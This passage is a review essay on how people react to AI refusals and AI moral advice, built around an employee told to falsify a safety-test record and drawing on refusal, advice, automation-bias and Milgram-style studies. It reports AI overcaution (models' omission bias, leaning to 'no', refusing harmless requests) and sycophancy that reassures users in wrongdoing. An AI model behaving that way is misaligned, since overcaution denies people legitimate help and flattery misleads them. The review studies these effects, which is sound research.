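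Zheng's team also found that the kind of reply strongly predicted how ethically appropriate people found it, even after allowing for the user's motive. The researchers suggest that a model's behaviour shapes people's idea of what is right. If so, a refusal might make the request itself look more doubtful. But people may also have rated a reply as more ethical because they liked it.

Refusing some questions doesn't seem to make an AI look more careful about the answers it does give, either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with answers that were correct, wrong or missing. Each person saw zero, two or four refusals. People who saw refusals rated the remaining answers as no more accurate than people who saw none did. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong ones, and least with refusals, although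 they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 questions, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Even the better score is close to the bottom of the scale. In both cases, the AI declined because it had found too little information or conflicting information, so the results may not apply to refusals on moral grounds. Those may be even less welcome. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Pasch in which users rated ethical refusals substantially lower than ordinary answers.

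### Trusting the refuser

In surveys about robots, people respond much more favorably to refusal. Participants in *When Robots Say No* read about requests such as a supervisor's order to carry an overloaded crate, and they trusted robots that refused far more than robots that obeyed. Some robots refused by expressing worry that someone might get hurt, and others by offering a safer alternative, such as fetching a trolley. Participants trusted both kinds almost equally, at 6.11 and 6.20 out of 7, though they found the worried robots more empathetic and the ones that offered an alternative safer. No robot refused bluntly, so we can't tell how much the tact contributed to this trust.

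Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 55 volunteers from two US Navy research and engineering centres to compare two warehouse robots. A remote worker told each robot to put down a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot obeyed, and the other refused, citing safety regulations. On a scale from 0 to 5, the volunteers rated the refusing robot 3.75 for trustworthiness and the obedient one 2.84. They would also rather have the refusing robot with them on a very hard task, though they found it less predictable.

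These people were judging someone else's order and probably thought it was bad before the robot refused. Briggs and Wasylyshyn mention a study by Malle and Phillips in which people trusted a robot more when its decision matched their own moral view. Trust that results from agreeing with a refusal gives us no reason to expect the refusal to persuade someone who disagrees.

The warehouse worker also seems not to have known about the exit. A refusal that supplies a missing fact helps the person who gave the order, and most people would change the order once they learned it. The plant manager and the employee already know that nobody did the test, so they learn nothing new from the software.

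People can therefore trust a machine that refuses and still carry on, or dislike it and give up. One employee might type in the false figure herself after the software refuses, then say in a survey that it was right to refuse. Another might curse the software but leave the record blank because the refusal made her nervous. The first employee would rate the software higher, even though its refusal stopped only the second.

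### Tact and reactance

Annoyance at a refusal could also turn into reactance, making the employee more determined to get the record changed than she was before she asked. Zheng's participants rated their frustration, but nobody measured whether the refusal made them want the answer more, and a frustrated person may still give up.

The robot experiments can't settle the question either, because almost everyone went ahead when the robot didn't object. All 10 students destroyed the tower, and 41 of 42 people switched the robot off. To detect reactance, we need a comparison group in which a fair number of people hold back, so that an objection can reduce that number. An objection may well have made a few people more stubborn, but they would have gone ahead anyway.

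One result hints that some students resented the robot. Across the first two versions of the protest, students who made the robot knock down the tower found it more annoying than those who left the tower standing, with averages of 3.4 and 1.6 on a nine-point scale. They gave these ratings at the end, so the annoyance may have made them press on, or they may have pressed on first and then resented the robot for making them feel bad about it, as Monin's participants disliked a person who had refused a task they had already done.

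Research suggests that tactful refusals may reduce the irritation. According to Nahar and colleagues, Wester and colleagues found that brief denials without a justification frustrated people more than refusals that offered some information. *When Robots Say No* also cites work by Jackson and colleagues, which found that phrasing matters when robots reject unethical commands.

The most promising way to refuse tactfully is probably to offer an alternative that gets part of the job done. The plant's software could decline to record a pass but offer to log the test as outstanding and book it for the next morning. Unlike a vague answer, this is clearly a refusal, and it gives the employee something to take back to her manager besides a no. The students in the tower experiment had such an alternative, since they could always send the robot to the yellow or blue tower, and that may be one reason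 so many left the red one alone.

### What people do next

In the first tower experiment, 8 of the 10 students whose robot protested sent it to a different tower at some point. The other two had left the red tower until last, so they had nowhere else to send it. Some of those who switched came back later. In the comparison of spoken and written protests, 29 of the 42 students switched to another tower after the robot objected, but 13 of those 29 eventually returned and destroyed the red one. Counting every initial switch as a success would therefore overstate how many students backed down for good.

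Some students bargained, even though the briefing sheet listed only four commands the robot could understand. One told the robot to knock the tower down and then rebuild it, and another offered to help with the rebuilding. These students wanted to make up for the harm but still have the tower knocked down. Similarly, an employee at the plant might promise the software that someone will do the test next week if it records the pass today.

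The studies of language models described here contain no comparable record. Zheng's participants read and rated one reply to each request. Nahar's participants moved on to the next question, and Nahar and colleagues recommend that future work examine what people do after a refusal, including whether they reword the question. So we know that people dislike refusals, but not how many drop the request, rephrase it, do the job themselves or take it to another system.

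Rephrasing takes the least effort of these, and whether it works depends on the model. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 language models and found that newer ones hold their position more often than older ones when a user keeps pushing. The tower robot gave way at the fourth order, and a user who has dealt with software like that will have learned to insist. If the plant's software keeps refusing, insisting won't work, and the employee has to decide whether she wants the false entry enough to make it without help.

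People may reword a harmless request because the AI refused it by mistake and they want to explain it better. A study would therefore have to record whether the person's purpose changed along with the wording. It would also have to follow people after they close the window. The students at Tufts had only one robot, so when it refused, they could argue with it or leave the tower alone. The plant employee has a keyboard and could do the work herself, and she very likely has another AI system on her phone that she could ask.

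## Does an AI's moral advice change what people do?

If the employee asks the AI on her phone whether to enter the false result, the AI is acting as an adviser. It can't block the entry and has no part in the work, so it can only affect what she does by changing her mind. Most experiments on AI moral advice ask people what they think about an invented dilemma. It is harder to find out what they do when following good advice would leave them worse off.

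### Advice about a die roll

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported was worth 50p, so a 6 was worth £3. The researchers paid everyone a fixed £1.20 and paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants the value of their report as well. Because the rolls were private, the researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied. But honest reports would average 3.5, so a clearly higher average in a large group means that some people lied.

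Before reporting, most participants read a short text encouraging them either to be honest or to cheat. People wrote some of these texts, and GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, generated the others after the researchers trained it on the human-written ones. Half of the readers knew whether a person or an AI had written their text, and the rest knew only that the two were equally likely. A comparison group read no advice.

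| Advice | Average report, source undisclosed | Average report, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| To be honest, from an AI | 4.01 | 4.07 |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.93 | 3.88 |
| To cheat, from an AI | 4.60 | 4.62 |
| To cheat, from a person | 4.59 | 4.59 |

People who read no advice reported an average roll of 3.99. Advice to cheat raised this by about 0.6 points, while advice to be honest barely changed it. It made no difference who had written the advice or whether participants knew the source. The share of sixes followed the same pattern. Honest reporting would produce about 17% sixes, but people reported 21% without advice, 22% after unlabelled AI advice to be honest, and 32% after unlabelled AI advice to cheat.

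Average reports were 0.59 points lower with an honest AI than with one that encouraged cheating, but no lower than with no AI at all. Whether the honest AI did any good therefore depends on which of these it is compared with.

The contrast between good and bad advice may be less sharp than it looks, because there was less dishonesty to remove than to add. Without advice, people's reports averaged about half a point above the honest average and two points below the maximum. Advice to cheat raised the average by about 30% of those two points. If advice to be honest had removed 30% of the half-point excess, the average would have fallen by only 0.15 points, which is too little to detect with groups of about 200 people. The 95% interval for the effect of the AI's advice to be honest runs from a fall of 0.28 points to a rise of 0.31. The best estimate is that this advice prevented no lying, but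 the experiment can't rule out that it removed a little over half of the excess.

### A reason to do what pays

Leib and colleagues think people tempted to break a rule for profit will do so if they can justify it to themselves. Such people can use advice to cheat as a justification, but they learn nothing new from advice to be honest.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read advice to cheat rated the justifiability of over-reporting at 41, compared with 28 among people who had read advice to be honest. AI and human advice had similar effects on these ratings. But participants gave the ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. On average, they considered themselves mainly responsible for what they reported, so they didn't simply blame the adviser. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl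 and Krügel, 2023) reports a similar tendency for users to take advantage of a bot's failures instead of correcting them.

Participants in the die-roll experiment were not under orders, and they kept whatever they gained by lying. How the explanation applies to the plant employee depends on which choice she would like to justify. If her bonus depends on the test result, or she is mainly worried about her job, she gains by making the false entry. The AI's objection would then be like the advice to be honest in the experiment, and probably about as ineffective.

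But if she gains nothing from the entry and dreads making it, she would like a reason to refuse, and the AI's objection gives her one. The same explanation then predicts the opposite result, that objections have a large effect and encouragement to obey has little.

Milgram found roughly the same thing. His participants earned nothing extra by continuing, and colleagues who rebelled changed far more people's behaviour than colleagues who urged obedience. But the rebellious colleagues acted instead of giving advice, and the participants could hear a man demanding to be let out, so the comparison is only suggestive.

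A direct test could keep the die-rolling task but pay everyone the same and have a supervisor order them to report sixes. If people mainly look for reasons to do what they already want, advice to be honest should lower the numbers they report in this version. Real employees under orders often both dislike the act and fear what will happen if they refuse, so the effect of an AI's objection would depend on which motive is stronger.

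### Advice does change moral judgements

AI advice has a clear effect when people only have to say what is right. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant saw one of these answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem. Some decided whether it was right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and others whether it was right to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

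The advice changed judgements in both versions, and it reversed the majority view on pushing the stranger. Its effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made also leaned towards the advice they had read. These results come from the 767 of 1,851 people who correctly identified both the advice and its source. People who read less carefully were probably less affected.

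*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas rather than trolley problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds out it is worth $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 people read six such dilemmas. Each came with four sentences of advice, written by the language model GPT-4o but attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants then marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

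People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The supposed author of the advice made no difference to this gap, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. Every participant read advice, so we can't tell from this study whether the selfish or the generous advice had more effect.

The second study measured trust and influence separately by having 490 people judge a dilemma before and after receiving advice. In between, they asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half of them useful answers and the others nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants trusted the nonsensical version much less, yet its advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much. Selfish advice made answers about 18 points more selfish, and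 generous advice made them 6 to 11 points more generous.

This counts against the prediction that an AI loses influence once it has refused a string of harmless requests. Salomons's robots did lose influence after a mistake, but players in that game were shown which card was correct, and people facing moral dilemmas get no such feedback. A few silly answers in an online study may also reduce an AI's influence less than months of irritating refusals at work. Even so, employees might complain about the software and still take its next objection seriously.

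In the third study, the chatbot gave all 663 participants the selfish advice to sell the laptop online. Some received plausible reasons for doing so, while others received only a restatement of the dilemma. The rest read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply.

Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons. Across those two groups, the average answer moved about 8 points in the selfish direction. Absurd reasons backfired, moving answers about 7 points in the generous direction, but the researchers hadn't predicted this, so the finding needs to be replicated. They conclude that people follow an AI's moral advice when it seems good enough, without weighing the argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) also found, in *Justification optional*, that 1,269 people accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice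 without them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a person.

Venerina and colleagues found the opposite, but these two studies are much larger, so the prediction that giving a reason makes an AI's refusal more persuasive now looks doubtful. A reason may still give the employee something to say when her manager asks why she stopped. But a bad reason could be worse than none. If the software refused because it took "pressure test" to mean coercing someone, she might feel more comfortable typing in the result herself.

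Other research also suggests that people follow AI moral advice despite trusting it less than human advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological, appealing to duties and rules instead of the best overall outcome. This is mildly encouraging for the plant, where an AI would probably object that falsifying records is wrong in itself. In a dissertation of four studies, Wolff found that people were much less likely to keep their first decision when advice opposed it, and that AI and human advice had comparable effects.

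### Judging and paying

The participants in these studies lost nothing by agreeing with generous advice. They could decide that the laptop should go to the uncle without giving up $100, whereas someone who reports a die roll of 2 instead of 6 gives up a chance of £2. This difference probably explains much of why good advice changed judgements of the dilemmas but not reports of the die roll.

The die-roll participants already believed that lying was wrong. After advice to be honest, they rated the appropriateness of over-reporting at only 26 out of 100, yet as a group they still reported more than honest people would have. If the employee already knows that the false entry is wrong, an AI that confirms it may barely change her opinion, and may affect her behaviour even less.

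Advice could matter more when the employee is unsure. Her manager may have told her that the test is a formality, or that another team did it last week. An AI that explains why this doesn't justify recording a pass could change what she believes she is doing. The vignette studies are more relevant here, although reading about someone else's dilemma differs from facing an angry manager. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found across two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, but that decisions based on negative emotions were less open to influence. If this extends to fear, advice would have the least effect on employees who are most afraid to refuse.

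### An adviser that usually says no

The employee should give less weight to an AI's "don't" if the AI often says it when nothing is wrong. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and they did so more often than people. This preference for inaction is called omission bias. Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found it again. They also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

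Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the team looked for the source of both biases by comparing two versions of the same model, Llama 3.1. Only the version trained to be a chatbot had them, so they probably came from companies' efforts to make models behave well. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they hadn't studied how people react to the biased advice.

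Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias with pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version the friend waits for permission, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless someone objects. A model that neither gives permission nor objects leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so it is choosing inaction rather than an outcome. Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of 218 pairs. Within each model family, larger models did it less.

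Those figures overstate how common the bias is, because the researchers chose dilemmas that were likely to reveal it. The average rate was about 30% in the selected pairs and 17% in a random sample. None of the eight models is among today's most capable, so the rates may be different now. A model's moral leanings can also change quickly. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two classic dilemmas shifted towards saving more people from one version to the next.

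An AI's objection is weaker evidence that an instruction is wrong if the AI also objects to many harmless instructions. Suppose, for example, that the employee thinks there is an even chance that an instruction is wrong, and the AI objects to 90% of wrong instructions. If it also objects to 10% of harmless ones, its objection should raise her estimate from 50% to 90%. If it objects to half of the harmless ones, her estimate should rise only to 64%, even though the AI catches just as many wrong instructions. Landes's second study suggests that people may not make this adjustment, in which case an overcautious AI would have more influence than it should.

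Omission bias can also make an AI approve of a harmful order. The bias helps when the manager wants the employee to type in a false result, because inaction prevents the harm. But if he tells her to keep quiet about the missing test, or to leave a faulty pipe in service, inaction causes the harm, and a model that favours inaction may advise her to obey. The wording of her question matters too. A model that leans towards "no" could answer "no" both when she asks whether to sign and when she asks whether to refuse, so she would learn more by asking both questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers.

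### An adviser that takes the user's side

An AI may also tell the employee what she seems to want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. If she writes that everyone signs these forms and her manager knows best, a sycophantic AI might reassure her that her decision is understandable. She would then have the kind of justification that increased lying in the die-roll experiment.

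*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people talked to an AI about their own personal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to one that didn't automatically take their side. The experiments measured intentions, such as whether people planned to apologise, but didn't check whether they acted on them. Still, because people were discussing their own conflicts, the results are closer to real decisions than judgements about a stranger's laptop are.

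Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help. 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had also been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

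Identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust it slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. Neither warning reliably made people less convinced that they were right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right include reductions about as large as the fall in trust. But such a label would probably help less than a company relying on it would hope.

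Leib and colleagues also found that telling people that advice to cheat came from an AI didn't reduce its effect. Both experiments suggest that the plant should change how its AI responds instead of labeling its advice as AI-generated. An AI that declined to reassure the employee could do some good even if its objection persuaded nobody, because it would no longer give her an excuse.

### Checking rules instead of making them

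People may accept an AI's objection more easily if the AI is applying a rule that someone else made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call this role moral compliance in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* and distinguish it from deciding what is right. They give the example of chatbots that refuse requests under predefined rules. The plant's software would have a similar role if it declined the entry because the site's safety rules require a reading for every test.

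Participants read about companies that had appointed either an AI or a human to check that their practices were ethical, in situations where breaking the rules would be profitable. In the first study, of 259 people, average willingness to buy running shoes was slightly higher for the company with the AI (4.9 on a seven-point scale) than for the one with the human (4.5). A second study, of 396 students, found similar differences for milk and T-shirts. In the third, of 299 people, a bank received an overall rating of 5.2 with the AI and 4.2 with the human.

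The researchers think people prefer the AI because it seems to have no hidden motive. A human checker might overlook a violation to protect a bonus, which an AI doesn't receive. Participants in the bank study suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives than the human (3.0 versus 4.4), and this difference statistically accounted for part of the AI's advantage.

A fourth study tested this explanation but did not confirm it. The researchers told some of the 601 participants that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If suspicion of humans explained the AI's advantage, this information should have removed that advantage. Ratings fell for both checkers, but the gap between them stayed almost the same. Participants still suspected the human more, so the information may not have worked as intended. Or people may prefer an AI checker for another reason, such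 as expecting it to be more consistent.

The preference also disappeared when people compared the two directly. In the fifth study, 302 people rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 entirely favouring the AI. The average was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People therefore thought the AI was better suited to enforcing rules than to making them, but they rated it roughly equal to the human at best. When asked why, 35% of those who considered the compliance role mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered the decision-making role.

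These results support the idea that an employee will be less likely to suspect self-interest when an AI objects than when a colleague does. They also suggest that the software should cite the plant's rule instead of presenting the objection as its own moral opinion. But the participants were imagining themselves as customers, who want somebody to stop a company from cheating. The employee is the person being checked, and she may agree that the software has no hidden motive but still wonder about the motives of the managers who installed it, particularly if one of them is now telling her to ignore it.

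## Do people who defer to machines also defer to one that says stop?

Automation bias may make an AI's objections persuasive even to an employee who distrusts the people who installed the software. An objection is a kind of output, so if she has the bias, the software's "no" should influence her more than its reliability warrants, and more than a "no" from an equally reliable colleague.

The evidence for automation bias comes from situations that differ from the employee's. The most relevant errors in Skitka's simulated cockpit are the commission errors, when students followed prompts that the gauges contradicted. Omission errors are less relevant because they happened when the machine gave no prompt. But nobody in the cockpit wanted the students to ignore the prompts, whereas the employee's manager wants her to ignore the AI's objection. The prompts also concerned facts the students were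 there to monitor, and the employee already knows that nobody did the pressure test.

Another difference that could make people more likely to heed the objection is that following a prompt to stop usually means doing nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action with the same outcome, so someone who can't tell whom to believe may prefer to stop. But for a person under orders, doing nothing is disobedience, and the manager will notice it.

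### A robot that disagrees about a target

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested machine advice on simulated life-or-death decisions. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong. It disagreed in half of the rounds, chosen at random.

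In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72% before they heard from the robot to 54% after it disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they changed their answer in 67% of such rounds, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. One version of the robot in the second experiment had no human shape and showed its answers in a text box, as the plant's software would. People still changed their answer 65% of the time when it disagreed.

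Holbrook's team calls this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, but given that assumption, it made sense to change their answers. They received no feedback, so the only clue that the robot was useless was how often it disagreed with them. Two advisers who are each right 72% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will disagree in about 40% of rounds, or roughly five out of 12. The robot disagreed in six, a difference that hardly anyone could have noticed. People who believe that an adviser is as accurate as they are should be equally willing to keep or change their answer when it disagrees. Participants in the second experiment had more reason to change, because they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

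People gave up the answer "enemy" more readily than the answer "civilian", which is the more interesting result for the plant. In the team's statistical models, the odds that people would reverse their decision about firing the missile were a little over twice as high when they had first identified the target as an enemy. The researchers think participants were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. If so, a machine that says "stop" has an advantage over one that says "go", because it recommends what most people would rather do anyway. But the models include rounds in which the robot agreed with the participant, so some of these people may have called the target an enemy and then held fire without any encouragement.

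The experiment can't show that a machine's objection influences people more than a colleague's, because it had no human adviser. It also had no commander, so participants who held fire on the robot's advice weren't disobeying anyone.

### Advice from an algorithm or an analyst

In May 2025, Kahn's team asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target in a hypothetical military task. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn had already run the same experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The new study compared the cadets with 702 of those adults who were similar in age and education.

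Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public and that their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. There were reasons to expect the opposite, since officers have to decide quickly and many lack the technical knowledge to see where a system might fail. But cadets also learn about military AI and expect to use it when lives depend on it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that education and experience with AI may explain the result, though they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey, and people who choose a military academy differ from other young adults in many ways besides their training.

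If training does reduce automation bias, a well-trained employee would take an AI's justified objections seriously and dismiss its mistaken ones. But cruder training, which only teaches staff that AI makes mistakes, would give her manager an easy way to dismiss any objection. The EU's requirement that human overseers stay aware of over-reliance could have this side effect, since it applies to a system's warnings as much as to its recommendations.

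An AI's track record also affects how much people defer to it. Kahn's team cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An AI that almost never objects without cause should therefore have the most influence when it objects, even if the objection is mistaken.

### When people have seen the machine make mistakes

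People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's recommendation in favour of human judgement, even when the algorithm is more reliable. The term comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and seen its errors, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it beat a human forecaster.

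Algorithm aversion cost lives in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn's team, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Holbrook's participants faced the same kind of question and usually deferred to the machine, but they were unsure of themselves and nobody was in danger. Those who stood by their answers had been more confident from the start, averaging 66 on a 100-point scale compared with 49 for those who deferred. A manager who sounds certain might give an employee that confidence, making the employee harder for the AI to sway.

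Whether people trust a machine too much or too little may depend largely on whether they can see its mistakes. Holbrook's participants couldn't, but the people who played the card game with Salomons's robots could, and most of those whom the robots misled never followed them again. An AI's objection to a harmless request is an unusually visible mistake, because the person who typed the request knows it was harmless, but when an AI fails to object to something harmful, nobody may find out for months. Users will therefore tend to think that a model that makes equal numbers of both errors is overcautious, and they may discount its next objection.

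The evidence is mixed on whether visible mistakes reduce influence. The chatbot that recommended daily interpretive dance lost people's trust but kept its influence on their moral judgements. Holbrook and colleagues also describe a study in which a robot made an obvious error and then reacted to it with humanlike expressions. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral robot that had made no error, apparently because it seemed intelligent for noticing the error. So when the employee explains that a request was harmless, software that acknowledges its mistake might keep more of its influence than software that just complies.

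### Rules and orders from machines

People who receive advice still make the decision, but they may hear an AI's "stop" as an order. Researchers have studied whether people accept orders from machines.

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) gave 977 Americans a rule that cost them money and helped nobody. Participants saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin vanished every second until they pressed a button, and they kept whatever was left. The rule was to press only after a minus sign changed to a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so anyone who followed the rule lost at least $1.20 of the $2. There was no penalty for breaking it. The researchers told half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the other half that another participant in online studies had chosen it.

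The researchers had predicted that people would follow the human's rule more often, but 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's. The sample was large enough to show that any real difference was probably smaller than 6.7 percentage points, which the researchers had taken from earlier research as the smallest difference that would matter. People felt much closer to the other participant than to ChatGPT, averaging 5.7 and 3.9 on an 11-point scale, but this didn't make the human's rule more effective.

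The rule told people to hold back from something profitable, which makes this experiment more relevant to objections than most studies of obedience. Its result seems to contradict the die-roll experiment, in which an AI's advice to be honest had no effect. The results may differ because people obey rules more readily than advice, or because the researchers backed this rule. They announced it in their own instructions, and participants may have taken "chosen by ChatGPT" to mean little more than that ChatGPT had drafted it. If so, participants were obeying a university's rule, and an AI's objection at the plant would have the same effect only if the employee thought the company backed it.

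People's willingness to follow a machine's rule also depends on whether others follow it. When Suri and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow ChatGPT's rule, 44% said they would if hardly anyone else did, and 66% said they would if nearly everyone else did. A newcomer to an office where colleagues routinely click past the software's warnings would therefore be less likely to heed them, even if she had no complaint about the software herself.

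In the experiment, neither people's attitudes to AI nor their trust in it predicted whether they followed ChatGPT's rule. In Holbrook's experiments, by contrast, people who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more often. The results may differ because the two kinds of deference have different causes. Believing that a machine is competent gives people a reason to accept its answer to a factual question, but not to accept its rules. An employee who relies on software for every calculation may not care when it tells her not to do something.

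Machines have also given orders to harm people. In the Polish version of Milgram's experiment, 90% of participants followed orders as far as the tenth switch, whether the orders came from a robot or a human professor. Science in Poland reports that two people refused in each group, at the seventh and ninth switches with the professor and both at the eighth with the robot. Each group had only 20 people, so the results are compatible with a true difference of 15 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also ended at the tenth switch, which left little room for differences to appear because the learner's protests had barely begun.

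On longer tasks, people seem to persist less for a robot than for a person. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) had people do the tedious job of renaming computer files and urged them on when they wanted to quit. About half continued for a robot, compared with 86% for a human experimenter. Haring and colleagues found a similar gap among military cadets who searched blurry radar images for targets. The cadets kept going for about 28 minutes with a human coach, but only about 8 to 11 with a robot. A robot may be able to get people to start a task as easily as a person can, but be worse at keeping them at it once they want to stop. That is a bad sign for an AI that objects to an order, since the manager can keep pressing after the AI has objected.

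Giving a machine formal power doesn't reliably make people defer to it. *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* (Hopkin) describes an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which robots were more persuasive as peers than as authority figures. The authoritative robot controlled rewards and penalties, and its power to punish seems to have backfired. *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that power increases compliance only if people accept it as legitimate, which would explain such mixed results. Its two experiments varied whether a robot's position was based on competence and a fair procedure, and people complied more when it was. So an AI that can lock the employee out of the records system may only annoy her unless she thinks it is entitled to do so.

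### Two experimenters who disagree

So far, only the machine has given orders. At the plant, however, the manager says "enter it" and the AI says "don't". Milgram created this conflict with two human authorities, one telling the participant to stop and the other telling him to continue.

The results can be counted in two ways because the session had two parts. Nobody could reach 450 volts in the first part, which ended at 150, so counting it means that no participants obeyed to the end. Haslam and colleagues rejected that count because the first part was too short to give everyone a chance to defy the experimenter. They used the second part, in which 4 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. Their count is fairer to compare with Milgram's other versions. By that count, obedience was about 42 percentage points below the baseline, though with only 20 participants, the 95% interval for the difference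 runs from about 19 to 66 points.

That fall doesn't seem to come just from having two experimenters in the room, because a second experimenter did not reduce obedience when he agreed with the first. In the one other version with two experimenters, the second took the learner's place when the learner was supposedly unavailable, and 13 of 20 participants obeyed fully, compared with 4 of 20 when the experimenters disagreed. These two versions determine the pooled analysis's estimate for disagreement between experimenters. Its coefficient of −2.01 is the difference between the log odds for 4 out of 20 (−1.39) and for 13 out of 20 (0.62).

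| Who gave which instruction | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| One experimenter: continue | 25 of 40 |
| Two experimenters, in agreement: continue | 13 of 20 |
| Two experimenters: one says continue, the other says stop | 4 of 20 |
| Experimenter: stop. Learner: continue | 0 of 20 |
| A teacher whom the experimenter had put in charge: continue | 11 of 20 |
| A teacher with no such authority, who only suggested shock levels | 4 of 20 |

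One dissenting authority reduced obedience almost as much as two rebelling peers did, probably for a different reason. A participant who joins rebelling peers has to disobey the experimenter, but when one of two experimenters says "stop", the participant can stop and still be obeying an experimenter. Stopping then takes no courage because he only has to choose which experimenter to obey, and most people chose the one who asked them to do less harm.

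The version in which the learner wanted to continue shows how much the speaker's position matters. When the experimenter told participants to stop and the learner urged them to go on, all 20 stopped. They followed the experimenter even though only the learner was at risk. If the employee thinks the AI has no more standing than the learner had, she should follow her manager's order just as readily.

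But an ordinary person can be given authority. When the experimenter was called away and left another teacher in charge, 11 of 20 participants followed that teacher to the end. When the other teacher only suggested shock levels, 4 of 20 did. Haslam's team attributes this gap mainly to the missing orders, since the experimenter had left the shock level open in the second case. Even so, the 11 participants show that people will accept commands from someone with no qualifications once the person in charge has delegated the job. A company could give its software similar authority by telling staff, in advance and in writing, that overriding the software's objection to a safety record requires a second signature.

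### A person says one thing and a robot another

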